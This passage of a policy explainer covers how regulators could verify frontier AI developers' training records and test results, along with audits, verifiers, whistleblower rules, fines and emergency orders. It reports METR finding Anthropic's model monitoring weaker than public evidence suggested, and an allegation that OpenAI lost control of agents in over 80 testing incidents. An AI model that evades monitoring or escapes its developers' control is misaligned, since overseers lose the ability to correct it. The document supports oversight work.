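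Both sides have to trust the cluster's chips and software. Harrow needs to know that only the agreed results can leave, and the checker needs to know that Harrow hasn't rigged the machines to approve everything. The cluster must also be able to reproduce the original training, which is difficult if the developer designs its own chips, as Google does.

The cluster could be much smaller than Tarn's. Redoing 300 of 30,000 segments takes 1 percent of the original chip time, so 3,000 chips like Tarn's could finish in about a month. A cluster of 1,000 would take as long as the original run.

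The method in *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) would reduce the checking work further. It divides fine-tuning into blocks, each covering a few layers of the model for a few steps, and rechecks a sample of them inside sealed hardware. This removes the need for a neutral building but brings back the need to trust the chip makers.

### How ready the methods are

| Method | What it confirms | Whom the parties must trust | Added cost | Largest test described here |
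|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript and replay | Sampled segments went as reported | The checker, who sees weights and data | Storage and replay; 13–50% more training time if replay must be exact | OPEN-1B, 1.6 billion parameters |
| Attestation | Known software turned known inputs into this model | Chip makers and anyone who can open the servers | 10–13% on one eight-chip machine; unknown for a large cluster | Full training of GPT-2; fine-tuning at 8 billion parameters |
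| Trusted cluster | Same as a transcript, plus test scores | The cluster's hardware and software | Building the cluster, plus replay | Proposal only |
| Sealed case with a second processor | Compute, data and methods used | Designers and makers of the device | Unknown | Proposal only |

None of these tests comes close to frontier scale. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper mostly by researchers at the think tank RAND, drew on 18 expert interviews and found a plausible way to overcome every technical obstacle it identified. But it predicts that determined governments could evade the technical methods until research makes substantial progress. A domestic regulator has an easier task, because it can send inspectors to a company and punish it for refusing to cooperate.

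Confirming Harrow's declared run doesn't rule out a hidden one. Baker and colleagues would compare the declared work with the most the chips could have done. Harrow's declared run accounts for only about 40 percent of Tarn's ceiling, so the checker has to judge whether the rest was lost to ordinary inefficiency or used to train a second model. Baker and colleagues list estimating how efficient a given job should be as an open problem. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes hashing all the traffic in and out of a cluster, so that a separate facility could later reproduce a sample of the jobs. It leaves that facility's design to others.

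Regulators could start now with the cheapest part, a law requiring developers to file hashes of their settings, data and checkpoints and to keep the originals for a few years. The hashes wouldn't verify anything by themselves, but a developer that later came under suspicion couldn't alter the record of its training run. Storing the checkpoints would cost the most, so the law might require only one a day, although auditors would then have to redo longer segments of the training.

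### Tying a test result to the model in use

Even a perfect record of training doesn't show which model Harrow tested. Its staff could run the pathogen test on a weaker version and sell a stronger one, or mix up two files. To rule this out, the test result has to include the hash of the tested model, and the service that customers use has to show the same hash.

In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) built a small system that confirms which model was tested without exposing it. The developer loads its encrypted model into a sealed environment, and the auditor loads the encrypted test questions and code. Neither side sees the other's files. The environment runs the test and publishes a signed record that links the score to the hashes of the model, questions and code. When a customer later uses the model, the service checks the model's hash against that record and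 signs each answer.

Their prototype used a compressed model with 8 billion parameters and ran on ordinary processors instead of AI chips. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with $0.12 on an AI chip without the protection, and generated fewer than two tokens a second. Much of this added expense and delay is avoidable. When Chantasantitam and colleagues attested to tests of similar-sized models on an H100 AI chip, recording the evidence added at most about 11 percent to the running time. The customer's side of the link is also commercially available. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a Microsoft service that publishes a verifiable list of the approved versions of its model, supporting software and standing instructions.

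Harrow's simplest step would be to add a hash to the "model version" line of its report. The hash has to cover more than the weights, because Harrow's low public-facing score on the pathogen test depended on safeguards, some of which may be filters that run separately from the model. If the hash covered only the weights, Harrow could remove those filters in July and the hash would still match. The September fine-tuning would change the hash, so the regulator would see that the May results belonged to an earlier version.

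A signature doesn't show that Harrow chose a good test or tried hard enough to bring out the model's abilities. The lower score its testers got with plain prompts could also have had a valid signature.

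## Checking reports and penalising failures

A signed hash can tie Harrow's test score to its model, but Harrow still chooses which scores to report. Suppose its June report gives the 3 percent score on the pathogen test with safeguards on, and leaves out the 22 percent that an outside tester reached after 40 hours. Suppose Harrow also trains a second large model for internal use and tells nobody, although the law requires a report.

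### How false and missing reports come to light

| Check | Could it find the missing 22 percent? | Could it find the secret training run? | Who pays? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency review | Only if the form has a line for it | Only by comparison with other records | Taxpayers, or developers through fees |
| Government retest | Yes, with enough access and effort | No | Taxpayers |
| Auditor or verifier | Yes, from the test logs | Yes, from the cluster's job logs | The developer |
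| Whistleblower | Yes | Yes | The employee, if the company retaliates |
| Cloud records | No | Yes, if Harrow rents the cluster | The provider |
| Incident | Only after someone defeats the safeguards | Only if the model does visible damage | The victims |

An official reading Harrow's report can spot a blank line or an implausible number, but needs the test logs to check more than that. The FRONTIER Act would not give the Under Secretary a general power to inspect developers or demand those logs. The official could ask to see the material behind an outside assessment only for the very largest developers.

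Government testers could rerun the pathogen test themselves. They would need to put in about as much effort as Harrow's outside tester did, because a five-hour attempt might produce a score near 3 percent and seem to confirm the false report. The EU's AI Office can demand access to a model for such tests and appoint independent experts to run them. In the United States, CAISI tests models only under voluntary agreements.

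### Protecting employees who speak up

Harrow's staff know about both omissions. SB 53 forbids a frontier developer from punishing an employee for reporting a concern to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a manager. This applies if the employee reasonably believes that the company has broken the law or that its work poses a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

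The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Harrow's pathogen testers would qualify. An accountant who noticed the chip bill for the secret run would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. The outside tester who reached 22 percent wouldn't qualify, because they aren't an employee. Illinois relies on its existing whistleblower laws, according to Developments Today's *Illinois is moving to set a state baseline for frontier model oversight*.

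The FRONTIER Act contains no whistleblower protection. It would let any member of the public report an incident confidentially, but the Under Secretary would not have to read the report, and nothing in the bill would stop Harrow from dismissing an employee who sent one. California's protection would probably survive the bill, because the clause displacing state law covers transparency, auditing and incident reporting. An engineer in a state without such a law would need Congress to add whistleblower protection to the bill.

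Congress could also pay whistleblowers for information. The Securities and Exchange Commission gives them 10 to 30 percent of what it collects in large cases. The same share of California's maximum fine of $1 million would be at most $300,000, which is poor compensation for losing a career in a small industry.

### Auditors and verifiers in the FRONTIER Act

The bill would require every large developer to hire an outside auditor once a year. The auditor would report whether the company had substantially complied with its own framework, explain any material departures and assess its internal controls. Harrow could make the auditor read documents on its premises and forbid copying, but it would have to provide the records, staff and systems the auditor reasonably needed. Harrow would have to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

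This kind of audit checks only whether the developer has followed the framework. The auditor would find the 22 percent figure in Harrow's logs, but could report a breach only if Harrow had committed to a specific limit.

Very large developers would also need a licensed verifier to judge whether their frameworks and safeguards are adequate. The process would work like this:

1. At least every six months, the verifier sends a report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time.
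2. Within 14 days, the developer tells the verifier how it will correct any faults.
3. Within another seven days, the verifier gives a signed opinion on whether those corrections are enough.
4. Within 30 days of the original report, the developer sends the government a summary that includes this opinion, and publishes a redacted copy of the report.

If new information undermines an earlier finding, the verifier has seven days to file a supplement. The verifier must refer a case to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours of deciding that a model fails the bill's standard in a way that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. Because the 72 hours start with that decision, a hesitant verifier could delay a referral by continuing to study the problem.

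If the president signed the bill in January 2027, Commerce would have until July to write the licensing rules. Even if it licensed a verifier immediately, existing developers would have another year to hire one, and the first report could arrive as late as January 2029.

The standard is also hard to apply, because a verifier has to decide whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature because there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. She wants companies to publish their evidence so that researchers can use it to develop standards. Her objection is strongest for loss of control, but a verifier can already establish from the records alone that Harrow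 left out a test result.

### Who chooses the verifier

Under the FRONTIER Act, developers would choose and pay both auditors and verifiers. This saves public money, but it gives a verifier that wants repeat business a reason to be lenient. The bill bars financial ties between a large developer and its compliance auditor, and forbids the developer to make the auditor's fee depend on the result. It leaves most conflict-of-interest rules for verifiers to Commerce. A verifier would lose its licence if models it had approved turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had identified the fault and the developer had failed to fix it.

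A dishonest verifier would face little penalty under the bill. The text forbids knowing misrepresentations, but the fines in that section apply only to developers. Verifiers would also be immune from lawsuits over catastrophes, except for deaths and serious injuries caused by wilful misconduct. The immunity is practical, since a small nonprofit could hardly insure itself against a billion-dollar disaster, but it makes the choice of verifier more important. Commerce could assign verifiers so that developers couldn't shop around for a lenient one, and charge developers a fee, as the bill already allows it to do for registration.

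### State and European alternatives

A proposal before the Massachusetts Senate would require independent evaluators to assess models for catastrophic risk every four months, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*. Harrow takes about four and a half months from the start of training to release, so a four-month cycle would put at least one evaluation inside that period, while a six-month cycle could miss it.

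California requires developers to describe their use of outside evaluators but does not require them to use any. Singer and colleagues call the state's approach "trust but verify". Companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, and public bodies check what they disclose. Singer and colleagues think California still has to strengthen its system for evaluating models. Until it does, the state will mostly be taking companies' disclosures on trust.

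The Illinois bill goes further, requiring annual reports that summarise independent safety tests, according to Developments Today. Amendments moved its deadline from 2027 to 2028, according to Capitol Wolf's *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances*. The FRONTIER Act would bar states from enforcing new auditing duties on AI developers, so it would probably displace the Illinois requirement and any similar one from Massachusetts.

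The EU relies more on its own officials. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand documents, test a model and require its developer to restrict it or withdraw it from the market. It can also fine a developer for supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, so Harrow could face a penalty for a false answer even if its safeguards were sound. These powers are only four months old. A request for documents is the mildest of them and the natural first step, and it could have revealed the outside tester's score.

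### What METR saw at Anthropic

METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests frontier models, has shown how much an outside reader can add. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argued that misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend, was unlikely to cause catastrophic harm. METR's reviewers read the internal version of the report rather than the redacted one released to the public.

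Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

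The internal version contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, and these led the reviewers to think that the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the published report could have reached the same verdict as METR and still trusted the monitoring too much. That mistake would become more dangerous as models improved, because safeguards would then have to prevent harm that the models' limited abilities prevent now.

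The review was limited because the reviewers worked only from Anthropic's report, so they had little chance of noticing anything the company had left out of both the public and internal versions. Anthropic also had the right to veto publication or redact any part of the review. It made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

METR had far better access for its next assessment, on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models.

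This assessment shows how a report can mislead without containing a false sentence. The public version of Anthropic's August report described a significant speed-up from AI that fell short of doubling the pace of research. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the internal version gave a central estimate just below a factor of two and described a higher figure as plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. The threshold mattered because Anthropic uses such measures as an early warning. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk from the July models was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

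Readers still can't check most of this for themselves. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could help other developers. Redactions mattered less in a pilot study of four companies, where METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* found that, apart from exceptions it noted, the redacted material was not important to its conclusions.

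Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, has close social ties to the industry and holds only the authority that Anthropic chooses to give it. METR discloses the ties and says it works from a research centre that also hosts some AI company staff. Its published criticism suggests that it can still be candid. The point about authority is harder to answer, because a company can withdraw an invitation after a bad review. The FRONTIER Act would give a verifier a legal right to the records, but a strict test of independence from the industry might exclude METR, which has more experience of this work than almost anyone.

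Anthropic let outsiders compare its public and private accounts, and they found differences that affected how far to trust its safeguards. Without such a comparison, readers can't tell whether a report differs from the private evidence in similar ways. This evidence comes from one company, but companies that refuse scrutiny may well be less careful than one that invites it. A regulator should therefore treat an unchecked report as the developer's own case for its model. At a minimum, the law could require an independent reader to see the unredacted version and state publicly whether the redacted parts would change a reader's conclusions. METR already does this in the summaries at the top of its reviews.

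### Do the fines deter?

| Law | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| EU AI Act | 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| FRONTIER Act (bill), reports and verification | $1 million per violation per day |
| FRONTIER Act (bill), registration | $10,000 per day |
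| FRONTIER Act (bill), emergency orders | $10 million per violation per day; for wilful violations, also a criminal fine of up to $1 million, ten years in prison, or both |

A developer deciding whether to hide something would consider the chance of getting caught as well as the fine. Suppose Harrow leaves a required report unfiled for 90 days, and has a 20 percent chance of detection:

expected fine = 0.20 × 90 × $1 million = $18 million

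A developer counts as large under the FRONTIER Act only if it has spent at least $1 billion on AI in the previous three years, so the expected fine is at most 1.8 percent of that spending. For Harrow, the expected fine is less than four days' rent on Tarn's chips. In California, where the fine doesn't grow by the day, the expected fine for the same failure to report would be $200,000, or one hour's rent.

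Whether a fine deters a company depends less on its budget than on what it gains by hiding the result. If an honest report would cost Harrow a $100 million contract, it would be better off staying silent even if it were certain to be caught and fined the full $90 million. To remove the gain, a fine has to be at least the gain divided by the probability of detection, which comes to $500 million if that probability is 20 percent. The EU's formula comes closest to this for big companies because its maximum fine rises with turnover, from $90 million for a developer with $3 billion in turnover to $900 million for one with $30 billion.

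These sums assume that the government collects the maximum. DuPont paid about 3 percent of its maximum penalty for withholding chemical data, and the same fraction of $90 million would be $2.7 million. Daily penalties clearly apply to a missing report, but they might not apply to a false one. Harrow could argue that it made a false statement only once, on the day of publication, and owes at most $1 million. The bill should specify that a false statement counts as a violation each day until the developer corrects it.

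Better detection may be cheaper than higher fines. METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic took about half a year of one person's time, which would cost roughly $160,000 at the $300,000 salary assumed for Harrow's reporting staff. An audit ten times as large would cost $1.6 million. If it raised the chance of detection from 20 to 60 percent, the expected fine would rise from $18 million to $54 million. Nobody has measured the real probabilities. An audit can also find mistakes that the company didn't know about.

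Besides fines, a company that makes a false safety claim risks losing customers and staff. According to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic has filed to sell shares to the public. Listed companies that mislead investors about their risks can face lawsuits from those investors. Personal liability would help too. Since 2002, American chief executives have had to certify their companies' financial reports and can go to prison for knowingly certifying false ones. The FRONTIER Act requires signatures from the lead auditor and the lead verifier but from nobody at the developer. Requiring a named executive to sign a statement would give that person a strong reason to ask whether the pathogen table was complete.

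### Stopping a model or cutting off its computers

An emergency order under the FRONTIER Act is meant for imminent danger. It would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the training, release or internal use of any frontier model, including one from a developer as small as Wren. A provisional order would need only a preliminary determination and would last up to 45 days. The developer would first get notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the Secretary decided that the danger left no time. A final order would need a written finding and would last 90 days, and each renewal would need fresh findings.

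The developer could ask for a hearing within ten days. The Secretary would have to decide within 30 days of the request and would bear the burden of showing that adequate evidence supported the order. But no court could review a provisional order until a final one replaced it, except on constitutional grounds. If an order stopped all work on Tarn's cluster for 45 days, the idle chips would cost Harrow about $216 million, more than twice the maximum fine for 90 days without a report. Anthropic's draft bill would have required a judge's approval before a model was blocked. That would better protect developers from an official's mistake, but it would delay action against a model that was already loose.

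The bill would also replace improvised restrictions with its emergency order procedure, which would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue to stop an action that bypassed the procedure. This is a gain for developers after the export controls on Anthropic in June, although an official could still cite some other ground.

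An order suspending a model binds anyone who knows about it and acts in concert with the developer, so a cloud provider such as Tarn could face the $10 million daily fine if it knowingly kept the model running. This is a sound way to involve Tarn in enforcement, because an official has already decided to suspend the model and has to justify that decision.

Cutting off Harrow's rented computers for filing a report late would be much harder to defend. A hospital that used Harrow's model could lose it overnight, and so could the engineers investigating the original fault. A developer with its own cluster would escape, so the penalty would fall hardest on companies that rent. Officials could also threaten a cut-off to extract concessions that no law requires. For paperwork failures, a regulator could first publish the company's name, then order a special audit at the company's expense, and withhold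 the receipt for its next large training run until the missing report arrived.

### Enforcement actions so far

OpenAI has faced most of the known legal action, nearly all of it under older laws. Florida sued in June 2026 over the safety of ChatGPT, on grounds including deceptive trade practices, negligence and public nuisance (PPC Land, *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*, 2026). After the Hugging Face break-in, Alabama's attorney general announced a subpoena (Alabama Attorney General, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026), and 15 states jointly demanded answers (Pennsylvania Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*).

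In February a watchdog group claimed that OpenAI had violated SB 53 with its GPT-5.3-Codex model, which the company denied (Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim* (2026)). The group could not make OpenAI hand over its records, and only the attorney general can seek the law's penalties.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November, but apparently not for breaking a reporting duty. *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (Xinhua, 2026) gives two grounds: public nuisance and the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta alleges that OpenAI tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about its safety practices. A breach of SB 53 could in principle support a claim of unlawful practice, but neither that article nor *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered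 changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) mentions such a breach. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified.

The state wants court orders to change OpenAI's practices, the surrender of any profits from them, and $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. If the court treated each of 53 undisclosed incidents as one violation, the two defendants would owe $265,000 in penalties between them. But California courts have sometimes counted each person deceived as a separate violation, and for a product as popular as ChatGPT, that could bring the penalties to billions of dollars.

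The figure of 53 comes from the complaint. Bonta alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to his investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. If that is right, state investigators learned of about three times as many incidents as OpenAI had published.
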